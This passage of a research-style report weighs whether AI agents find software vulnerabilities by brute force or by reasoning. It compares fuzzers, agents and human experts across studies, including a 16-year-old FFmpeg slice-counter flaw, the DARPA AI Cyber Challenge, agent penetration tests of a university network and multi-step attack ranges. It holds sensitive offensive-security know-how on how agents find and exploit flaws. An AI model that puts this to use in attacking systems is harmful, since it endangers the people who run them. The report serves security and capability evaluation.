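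Real fuzzers have ways around such checks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes how the fuzzer AFL++ can draw on a dictionary of meaningful values when it changes an input. White-box fuzzers analyse the code and use a mathematical solver to work out which inputs would send the program down each path. A solver could also pass the four-byte check in one try, so an agent that does this isn't by itself showing humanlike understanding.

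Random fuzzing sits near the brute-force end of the scale because earlier results don't affect the next input. Coverage-guided fuzzing is more directed because it builds on inputs that reached new code, and this guidance can help a good deal. In *A Study of the Reliability*, the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL++ found 10 crashes and 7 hangs that classic random fuzzing of the same programs had missed.

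Directed fuzzing relies less on brute force than ordinary fuzzing because it concentrates on particular lines of code, but someone has to choose those lines. In a test described in *new bug in ffmpeg*, a security expert picked suspicious places in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and a directed fuzzer called WindRanger then found a failure at one of them. An agent that reads code can pick the suspicious places itself, and can try to work out an input that triggers a failure instead of relying on random changes to produce one.

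### Why more machines find few new bugs

Böhme and Falk studied what happens when a fuzzer gets more computing power. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so they could count how many the fuzzer had found at any moment.

They simulated the extra machines by dividing all the times in the records of real runs by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if more machines had produced the same inputs sooner. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly. Real machines don't, so finding more bugs should take more machines than the simulation suggests.

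Each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities, so finding linearly more vulnerabilities took exponentially more machines. Extra machines helped much more with finding the same vulnerabilities faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would find in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find.

The reason is that some bugs are far easier to hit than others. If p_i is the chance that a random input triggers bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

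S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

This is the formula for repeated attempts, summed over all the bugs. A fuzzer will probably have found a bug once n is well above 1/p_i. Suppose each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the easiest bug, a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the second easiest, a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the third, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then lets the fuzzer find roughly one more bug, and finding ten more takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many inputs.

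Böhme and Falk assumed a similar spread of difficulties in their simulations, which produced curves much like the real ones. They note that the effort needed would not grow exponentially if all the bugs were equally hard to find, or if only one remained. Their mathematical model covers only fuzzers without coverage feedback, although their experiments used fuzzers that had it.

In the paper's example, Google stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million, and finds five more. An attacker who wanted another five after those were fixed would need at least 250 million machines. But this assumes that everyone keeps using the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner who responded to the paper, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can cut the cost "by orders of magnitude". In the formula, adding machines raises n, while improving the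 search method raises the p_i.

An agent that reads the code can see what value triggers a bug, so it might easily find one that a fuzzer has a one-in-4.3-billion chance of triggering. But some bugs may be easy for agents and others hard, so agents could face a similar curve that starts from a different set of easy bugs.

### Old flaws in heavily fuzzed code

FFmpeg is a good place to look for such a difference because it has been fuzzed so heavily. Google (2014) described more than two years of continuous fuzzing of the library, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. Two years on 500 cores is 1,000 years of processor time, and this was one of many efforts.

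Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, one of its most popular video formats. Carlini and colleagues explain that each frame of an H.264 video consists of one or more slices, each a run of small blocks of pixels. FFmpeg numbers the slices and records each block's slice number in a table. The slice counter can grow very large, but each table entry has only 16 bits, so it can't hold a number above 65,535. FFmpeg also uses 65,535 to mean that a block doesn't belong to any slice yet.

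Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so this ambiguity is normally harmless. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same as the "no slice" marker. FFmpeg then treats a block outside the picture as a real neighbour from the same slice, writes to memory it shouldn't, and crashes.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, so the vulnerability existed when Google was fuzzing FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, which they see as a sign of the "qualitative difference" that advanced models make. They also say the flaw isn't critical and would probably be hard to turn into a working attack. It was one of several important findings from several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 in total.

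Fuzzers could miss this flaw even though they ran the faulty code, because reaching a line is not the same as triggering its flaw. Almost any H.264 video makes FFmpeg compare slice numbers, but the comparison goes wrong only when a frame has an absurd number of slices. The chance that an input triggers a flaw is

p = r × t,

where r is the chance that it reaches the line and t is the chance that it then meets the other conditions. If r is 90% but t is one in a trillion, a fuzzer needs about 1.1 trillion tries on average, even though nearly every try runs the line.

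Coverage feedback mostly helps with r. A video with 40 slices may run exactly the same code as one with four, so a simple coverage measure scores them the same. AFL and LibFuzzer give some credit for running the same branch more often, but that evidently wasn't enough to lead them to 65,536 slices. An agent that has noticed the 16-bit limit knows which number to increase and can write a short program to generate the frame.

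Google's agent, Big Sleep, has also found flaws in software that fuzzers test heavily. Schneier and his co-authors report that in August 2025 Google credited it with finding dozens of new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) lists the database SQLite and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, among these projects. Big Sleep looks for new bugs that resemble known ones. Its finds are good evidence that agents can add to what fuzzing achieves, but weaker evidence about how they do it, because Google hasn't disclosed Big Sleep's design.

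### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested fuzzers and language models together in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the systems had no general internet access, so they couldn't look up solutions.

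Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the teams' code and results in *SoK*. The final had 63 target flaws, most of which the organisers had written so that they would not be in the models' training data. Schneier's essay reports that the teams found 54 "new vulnerabilities", but that phrase could mislead, because most of the targets were planted. The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in 10 projects.

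All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Six had models create seeds, usually by writing small Python programs that generated the inputs. Five also had models try to trigger flaws directly, and passed the results to the fuzzers. Even failed attempts could help, because a small random change might turn a near miss into a crash. Three systems also gave models reports of the code that the fuzzers had reached.

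The final scores are a poor guide to which technique worked best. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, because several other systems malfunctioned during the competition. They therefore ran their own test of ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same flaws, with three runs of up to six hours on 16 cores for each relevant entry point.

| Language | Target flaws | Fuzzing alone | Only the teams' systems | Neither |
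|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did well on C, where the organisers had made many of the flaws easy to find because they mainly wanted to test repairs. It did badly on Java, partly because the programs needed inputs with a complicated structure. Many of the Java flaws also made programs hang or run out of memory, which is harder for a fuzzer to handle than a crash.

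Fifteen of the 22 flaws that only the teams' systems found were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change and asked it to find the flaw in it. A model can read the change and work out how to reach it. Two teams had also built directed fuzzers, but in these tasks the fuzzers did not help them find any flaw that the other teams had missed. Models also helped when an input had to follow a strict file format, or when the program decompressed or decoded it before reaching the flaw, because random changes usually ruin such inputs.

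Neither the models nor the fuzzers found two of the C flaws. Both flaws required several steps of encryption or similar calculations, and the models' small errors added up. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting models use tools for those calculations. On one Java program, the fuzzers kept hitting the same easily triggered hang, which stopped them from reaching deeper flaws.

This is good evidence that models added something, but it doesn't measure how much, because the table compares one method with the combined finds of several systems, and the budgets differed. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models deserve most of the credit because three of the teams found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, despite adding little besides models to basic fuzzing. The teams also missed some flaws that the fuzzing test found, often because of mundane problems such as a full disk.

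*OSS-CRS* (2026) concludes from the competition that models, fuzzing and program analysis work better together than separately. Later systems have continued to combine them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes one that found 36 of 40 flaws from the final, as well as 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 projects that were already being fuzzed continuously. Developers have confirmed 26 of the new flaws.

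A better model can improve fuzzing even when the fuzzer tries all the inputs. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), agents set up and adjust fuzzing campaigns for 20 software libraries. Replacing the model DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2, while keeping the rest of the system the same, increased the number of code branches covered by 18%, because the new model directed the same kind of trial and error better.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

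Few studies give agents and fuzzers the same budget on the same programs. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) comes close. It compared LISA, in which a model writes and repairs tests, with the standard setup from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and gave each three hours. LISA covered more code in most of the libraries tested. The fuzzer covered more in SQLite and the image library libpng, which have a lot of code for handling malformed inputs, and random changes are very good at producing such inputs.

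The time limit probably favoured the model, because fuzzing campaigns often last for days or weeks. Coverage is also an imperfect measure of success, as the FFmpeg flaw shows.

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, counted flaws instead. They gave three systems four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 of model use per target. Claude Code is a general coding agent that reads the code and runs tests when it chooses. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, is built around fuzzers, with models to guide them. Code-Augur is the researchers' own combination of the two approaches. The targets came from the competition and from a collection of recently disclosed flaws. The results with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

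| System | Known flaws found | New flaws found | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $73.90 |
| Code-Augur | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45.41 |

Claude Code found 80 flaws to Atlantis's 65 and spent about a fifth as much on models. This only slightly favours reading code over fuzzing, because Atlantis failed to run on two of the projects and its makers had designed it for a competition with larger budgets. More than half of each system's new flaws came from a single project. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two systems were almost level on the competition targets, at 36 and 35. The study didn't test a fuzzer without a model, so it doesn't show by how much an agent would beat one.

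Code-Augur combines an agent with a fuzzer. When the agent decides that a piece of code is safe, it must write the assumption behind that decision into the program as a check. The fuzzer then searches for an input that violates the check. If it finds one, either the code has a flaw or the agent has misunderstood the code.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. Two parts of the program must agree on how many colour channels each pixel has. A special setting skips the comparison between them, but the code appears to guarantee that they agree, so an agent could easily conclude that it's safe. A mismatch has no visible effect until much later, when the program reads too much memory. Ordinary coverage feedback doesn't register the mismatch as progress. If the agent adds a check that the two numbers are equal, the fuzzer gets a signal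 as soon as they differ.

Code-Augur found 117 flaws with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent found 54 by reading the code, 45 came from the fuzzer breaking checks based on the agent's idea of what ought to be true, and only 18 came from ordinary fuzzing crashes. The fuzzer therefore took part in more than half of the discoveries, but most of those also depended on the agent. The fuzzer was useful because it could test the agent's ideas without sharing the agent's blind spots.

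### What follows when fuzzers missed a flaw

Fuzzers missing a flaw for years is evidence against one version of the brute-force explanation, in which the agent that found it changed inputs blindly and tested more of them than the fuzzers did. Suppose that Mythos Preview's runs on FFmpeg tested 50,000 inputs altogether. If each of Google's original 500 cores could test 100 videos a second, they would have tested as many in one second. The total and the speed are invented, but the real gap was surely enormous. The agent can't have succeeded that way, but this doesn't show that it reasoned its way to the flaw.

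Sometimes, though, fuzzers miss a flaw because of how they run the program or check the result. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and another only when the program ran the same input twice. Logic flaws may never cause a crash, so a fuzzer can trigger one without anyone noticing. Such misses are better evidence that the fuzzer's success check was inadequate than that finding the flaw takes intelligence.

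Pattern matching over the code is harder to rule out as an explanation. The FFmpeg flaw is a variation on a common programming mistake, storing a number in a space too small to hold it. An agent that has seen many examples of this mistake could flag a 32-bit counter next to a 16-bit table as a possible bug without first understanding how FFmpeg decodes video.

Park and Yun's experiments suggest that familiar patterns help agents a lot. Their system, AFuzz, gives an agent a past bug and asks it to look for the same mistake elsewhere. In about a month, it found 37 new bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, not counting three duplicates. They also compared agents with and without past bugs at three levels of reasoning effort, with about $1,000 for each run. Agents with past bugs found three, two and four flaws at the three levels, while agents without them found one, one and none.

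If past bugs made no difference, a split of at least nine to two in their favour would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the agents without past bugs also lost the stage that analysed those bugs. But these agents tended to repeat earlier ideas, which fits Park and Yun's explanation that past bugs gave the search a better direction.

An agent can still have much work to do after it has a pattern to follow, as one of the V8 flaws shows. Big Sleep had found that one of V8's compilers stored a count in 16 bits even though the count could exceed that limit. AFuzz started from that bug and found the same mistake in another compiler, where the code looked quite different. The agent had to use another programming language to push the count over the limit there. Park and Yun argue that a fuzzer starting from the old bug would have stayed too close to its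 original trigger, and that a tool that matches fixed code patterns would have missed the resemblance.

The agent had to recognize the same mistake in unfamiliar code, which is fair to call pattern matching, though the pattern was abstract. It then had to work out separately how to trigger the bug.

Agents still needed repeated attempts. Park and Yun took the past bugs that had led to 21 discoveries and ran AFuzz on each five more times. At the highest effort, its full version found 15 of the 21 flaws again at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of 105 runs, even though every run started with a clue that had worked before. A search can depend on many attempts and still differ from fuzzing, because in each attempt the agent may reread the code and make a new guess about where it goes wrong.

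## How agents compare with human experts

An agent that rereads code and makes a new guess after each failure works much as a person would. Its failures are a sign of brute force only if skilled people search in some better way. Researchers have studied this question by watching experts work and by giving experts and agents the same targets.

### How experts search

Before language-model agents could hack, Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018). Some tested software before its release, and others looked for flaws in it afterwards. Both groups followed a common process and relied heavily on experience.

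The second study, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), observed 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does, usually without its source code. Each recreated a recent job on a shared screen and explained their choices. They typically began with an overview, listing the text and system functions the program used. They then scanned the most promising parts for familiar patterns. Once they had a specific hypothesis, they tested it, and 13 of the 16 did so by running the program under chosen conditions. They then went back to scanning, with a better idea from the result of what to look for.

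Participants mostly relied on experience to choose where to look. One participant, who examined iPhone apps, worked through a ranked list of functions that developers often misuse. When experience didn't help, participants used crude rules, such as starting with the largest functions.

Human experts can rule out some of their wrong guesses with little effort. One expert wondered whether a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been written there. A fuzzer could try inputs for a year without ruling this out. He ruled it out by tracing the four possible paths through the code. The program wrote to the memory first on two of them and exited before reading it on the other two.

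Automated guessing played a small part. Six participants altered inputs by hand, and only one described using an automated fuzzer, after first learning where to aim it. These counts are rough because participants may not have mentioned everything they did. They were recreating finished jobs, so they probably also left out some dead ends, although the interviewers asked to see them.

Human experts use directed search with a good deal of trial and error. Mythos Preview follows a very similar routine. It rates files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, reads the most likely ones, proposes a flaw and runs the program to test for it. But two searchers can follow the same routine and differ greatly in how good their hypotheses are.

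Experts who test networks rely more on tools. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, observed ten professionals, all of whom started with automated scans and then checked the results by hand. The two highest scorers combined scanning with their own thorough analysis, while weaker testers trusted the tools too much and missed opportunities. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* attributes the difficulty of finding flaws at scale partly to the human effort of setting up automated tools, and agents can now do much of that work.

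### A live university network

Lin and colleagues also gave agents the professionals' task of finding flaws in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for about ten hours. The researchers counted only the agents' first ten hours of work.

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, has a supervising model that hands tasks to sub-agents and a separate stage that checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

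The scoring rewarded depth more than ordinary penetration testing does. A flaw earned from 1 to 8 points for severity, plus a complexity score based on how hard it was to detect (D) and to exploit (E):

complexity = D + E if the tester exploited the flaw, or D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed it.

These are some of the results:

| Tester | Valid reports | Severity | Complexity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
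| Best human | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best human | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Only two people had a higher complexity score, so its high total didn't come from a large number of easy findings. The third-best human relied more on such findings, reporting many serious flaws that were fairly simple to find or exploit.

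ARTEMIS could search more broadly because it could immediately send a sub-agent to investigate each promising scan result, whereas one of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS ran few sub-agents at once, though, averaging fewer than three. The ten people together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so no single tester covered much of the network.

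The best professionals tended to use one flaw to reach further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on. On a remote-control system called TinyPilot, ARTEMIS reported minor misconfigurations but missed a flaw that let eight of the ten professionals run commands on a Windows machine.

That miss happened partly because ARTEMIS couldn't operate a graphical interface. On an older management server, though, its tools gave it an advantage. The server's login page wouldn't load in modern browsers, so the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Six of the professionals had found the same flaw on a newer server, so they evidently knew what to look for.

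Agents and professionals differed more clearly in how often their reports were false. Only 2 of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS versions. ARTEMIS once took a server's "OK" response as proof of a successful login. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

Lin and colleagues then took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail. It found the target in 7 of 12 trials with the three more detailed levels, but in only 1 of 8 when given just general information or the name of the machine. It could carry out all four attacks, so its main difficulty was recognizing what to attack. However, they tried each hint level only once per flaw, and more detailed hints didn't always help.

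The cost comparison is less favourable to agents than the study's headline figures of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS and $60 for a professional. The $18 version of ARTEMIS was the weaker one, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. At those rates, ten hours of work cost about $66 per valid report for the better version, about $87 for a professional and about $30 for the cheaper version. These figures exclude the cost of checking invalid reports.

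Running longer doesn't seem to explain all of ARTEMIS's success either. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, while the version of ARTEMIS that used the same model, GPT-5, had ten hours and produced only two more valid reports. ARTEMIS's findings were more complex, though, and the two systems differed in harness as well as running time.

Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which might favour testers who dig deeper. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions, by both people and agents, that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show which of the two would do better with few attempts.

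### Ten web challenges, with and without a target

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes a joint test with Irregular on ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on one from a real company's systems. Every task had a flag, so solvers could tell when they had succeeded. An experienced penetration tester solved all ten before the agents tried them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then solved the same nine.

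Counting failed runs, the cost per success was less than $1 on six of the sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The largest reward for any of the original flaws was $27,500. However, these costs exclude the work of building the agent and choosing the target, and the choice of target turned out to be important.

When the testers pointed the agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, even though the flaws were the same. The agents jumped between sites and often left a promising lead before following it through, while the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. On this evidence, the agents directed their work well within a target but were bad at choosing which target to pursue. A success still cost less than $10, so an attacker could afford to make up for bad choices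 with extra runs.

Two of the agents' failures conflict with the common view that they try everything. One site had an open folder with a common name. Human testers find such folders quickly with a standard tool that tries a long list of names, but the agents wrote their own lists. If the list lacked the right name, they moved on to sophisticated attacks and never found the folder. On the site that no agent solved, the answer was in old versions of code that the company had published on GitHub, but the agents kept attacking the website itself.

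A real investigation had a similar result. Wiz wanted to know how an intruder had got into a server that showed visitors only a blank error page. Its staff gave an agent about five folder names from an initial scan, and the agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them, looking for a subtle flaw. A human investigator then took about five minutes to try a list of 350,000 possible names, find an exposed management page and log in with its default password.

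The human investigator succeeded here by brute force, but had a good reason to try it. The security alert suggested that something was hidden on the server, and the short list of folders hadn't revealed it. The agent reasoned at length from the wrong assumption. The comparison wasn't equal, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and didn't start from the same partial list. Wiz sums up the difference as "AI iterates; humans pivot", but ten exercises and one investigation are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

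*AEGIS* (2026) supports Wiz on some points. Its researchers looked at where agents got stuck during simulated attacks and judged what a skilled tester would have done with the same information. Skilled testers usually explore broadly before committing to an approach, and they test an idea when unsure. The agents narrowed their search too early and dismissed ideas without testing them. One agent rejected an exploit because the version number didn't match. Such exploits sometimes work anyway, so an expert would have used a little more trial and error.

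Newer models have overtaken all those that Wiz and Irregular tested. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that frontier models can now solve some of its private challenges that no earlier model could. Agents still have difficulty choosing where to look. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which included GPT-5.5, most agents improved substantially when researchers gave them the addresses of the vulnerable pages. Telling them the type of flaw as well helped less, and less consistently. Despite this weakness in exploration, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in a widely used program that was not one of the intended targets.

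### Larger contests and newer agents

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a much larger comparison in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents and 958 were human-only. About 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one. Teams chose whether to use AI, and people supervised the AI teams, so the contest tested people working with agents.

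Across the whole field, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5%. The best AI teams were three to four times as fast as the best human teams, but only one team, a human one, solved all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32.

That last result is weaker evidence of human superiority than it looks. There were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, so if the two groups had been equally strong, a human team would still have finished first about 89% of the time. The falling ratio is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that agents add more where human skill is scarce.

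According to SecurityBrief US, the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a similar habit among less expert contestants, who went "answer shopping" by prompting the AI again and again but rarely reached a solution that way.

Pogorelec also covers Hack The Box's 2026 contest, where 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three a year earlier. Changes in the challenges and the contestants could explain part of that rise, and strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

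*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest direct comparison with people. In an earlier study at the research organisation RAND, novices and technically skilled users almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, later solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person did little more than restart stalled processes.

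This result is striking, but it doesn't compare the agents with experts. At least once, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target. The challenges had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues argue future tests should include.

### Whether agents are just faster humans

People often say that agents do what human hackers do, only faster. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* takes this view of human teams working with agents, describing AI as "increasing the speed at which strong expertise can be applied". There is good evidence that agents are faster. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes an agent, CAI, that worked through 54 challenges for $109, compared with $17,218 for human labour, which is about 355 hours of work at the paper's hourly rate. But the paper credits CAI with human speed "but not human strategic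 reasoning".

The claim leads to a testable prediction. If a human team solves H(t) challenges in t hours, an otherwise identical team that works a times as fast solves H(at). When a is greater than 1, the faster team is never behind, however long the contest lasts.

In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a hacking contest with about 180 teams and 30 challenges. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Claude therefore can't have been just a faster version of the teams that overtook it, since it ran out of challenges it could solve while they kept solving more. Newer agents might keep making progress for longer, but this result shows that solving challenges quickly is different from being able to solve more of them.

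The ARTEMIS study also supports this, because people and agents found different flaws in the same network. Some of those differences came from tools and may disappear as agents learn to use graphical interfaces. Breadth of knowledge may be a more lasting difference. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used one agent workflow to look for flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, device firmware and web applications. Few people are expert in all of these, so an agent that can switch between them does more than speed up one specialist's work.

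Even if experts would use exactly the same techniques, that wouldn't show that the agents succeeded by brute force. Knowing a technique doesn't tell us how the searcher chose it, which was also true of the familiar attacks that the NCSC described.

Speed is as ambiguous as low cost, because an agent can finish sooner either by making many quick tries or by choosing its tries better. If an expert needs 100 tries of an hour each, an agent could be 60 times as fast by making the same 100 tries at a minute each, or by thinking for 50 minutes before each try and needing only two. Agents that work in parallel can cut the time further without choosing any better.

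An agent that does in hours what takes a person weeks can succeed where the person would be too late, even if their work is otherwise the same. If a company needs ten days to install a security update and a human attacker needs three weeks to write an exploit for the flaw the update fixes, the company is protected before the exploit is ready. If an agent writes the same exploit in five hours, the company is exposed for more than nine days.

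## Whether more attempts or a better model produces the success

Speed and cost alone don't show why agents succeed, so researchers can learn more by varying the model and the budget separately. If the same model does better with a larger budget, the gain comes from doing more, which may mean more thinking as well as more guessing. A newer model that does better with the same budget is using it more effectively.

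### Budgets and models on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has varied both. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One range required a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

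Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This supports the view that volume explains the agents' success, especially since an attacker needs no particular skill to buy more tokens.

But newer models got much further with the same number of tokens. Given 10 million tokens on the company network, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. GPT-4o couldn't have caught up by using more tokens, because its performance levelled off well before 10 million, as Epoch AI notes.

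The logarithmic pattern also means that later steps take many more tokens than early ones. A model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens would complete about 16 with 100 million, a gain of 59%. The first ten steps used about 1 million tokens each, and the next six about 15 million each. The later steps may need more work, or the agent may be spending most of the extra tokens on dead ends.

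None of the seven models finished either attack, and the best run reached step 22 of 32. Newer models soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the company attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so finishing took both a better model and a large budget.

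Tests of cheaper models show what a large token budget can achieve without frontier ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of models that anyone can download, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. One of them, GLM-5.2, reached step 7 of the company attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The US standards agency NIST reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5.

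GLM-5.2 was as efficient as the best models on the early steps, so a slow start doesn't explain why it fell behind. Once models stall, they make little further progress with the rest of their budget, but AISI can't tell whether they stall because one step is too hard or because they lose track of a long attack.

Cheap models are better value on easier targets. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. On the shorter tasks that both models solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so an attacker would gain nothing by paying for Opus. On the company network, however, DeepSeek's average was below that of an older Claude model. AISI ran only ten attempts per model there, too few to show what 71 would achieve.

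Results on these ranges probably overstate how much persistence helps. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the agent starts inside the network. A failed step uses tokens but doesn't end the attack.

### Why long tasks need large budgets

AISI and Irregular also tested agents on collections of separate hacking tasks, most of them much shorter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones. An average run at AISI's highest limit cost about $10, which almost any attacker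 could afford.

The tasks that need the most tokens tend to be the ones that take people longest. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed on a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. The relationship is a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)^b,

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If one task takes a person ten times as long as another, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

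This is evidence against the crudest kind of brute force, in which agents have to guess a whole chain of steps before learning anything. Token use would then increase enormously as tasks got longer, and AISI's figures show no such increase. However, the figures necessarily exclude tasks that no agent solved, and some of those may require that sort of search.

The power law doesn't show that agents choose their steps well, because the work required by a blind search that checks every step also grows in proportion to the task's length. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Both explanations predict this pattern, because brute-force search requires a check to know when to stop and directed search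 requires results to learn from.

Tests at a fixed token budget isolate the contribution of better models because the gains can't come from using more tokens, though newer models may use tokens more efficiently. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. AISI sets the reliability at 80% and, for its long-run comparisons, the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a separate study by Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

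Larger budgets also lengthen the horizon. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If horizons double every 4.7 months, better models would take about 13 months to produce the same gain. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the collection takes an expert about 12 hours.

Some very long tasks no longer need a large token budget. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. The two-hour estimate is lower presumably because it draws on the whole collection, including some tasks that people finish quickly but agents still struggle with. A large number of attempts does not easily explain such reliable success on the long tasks with so small a budget.

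### Why a smooth curve does not prove blind search

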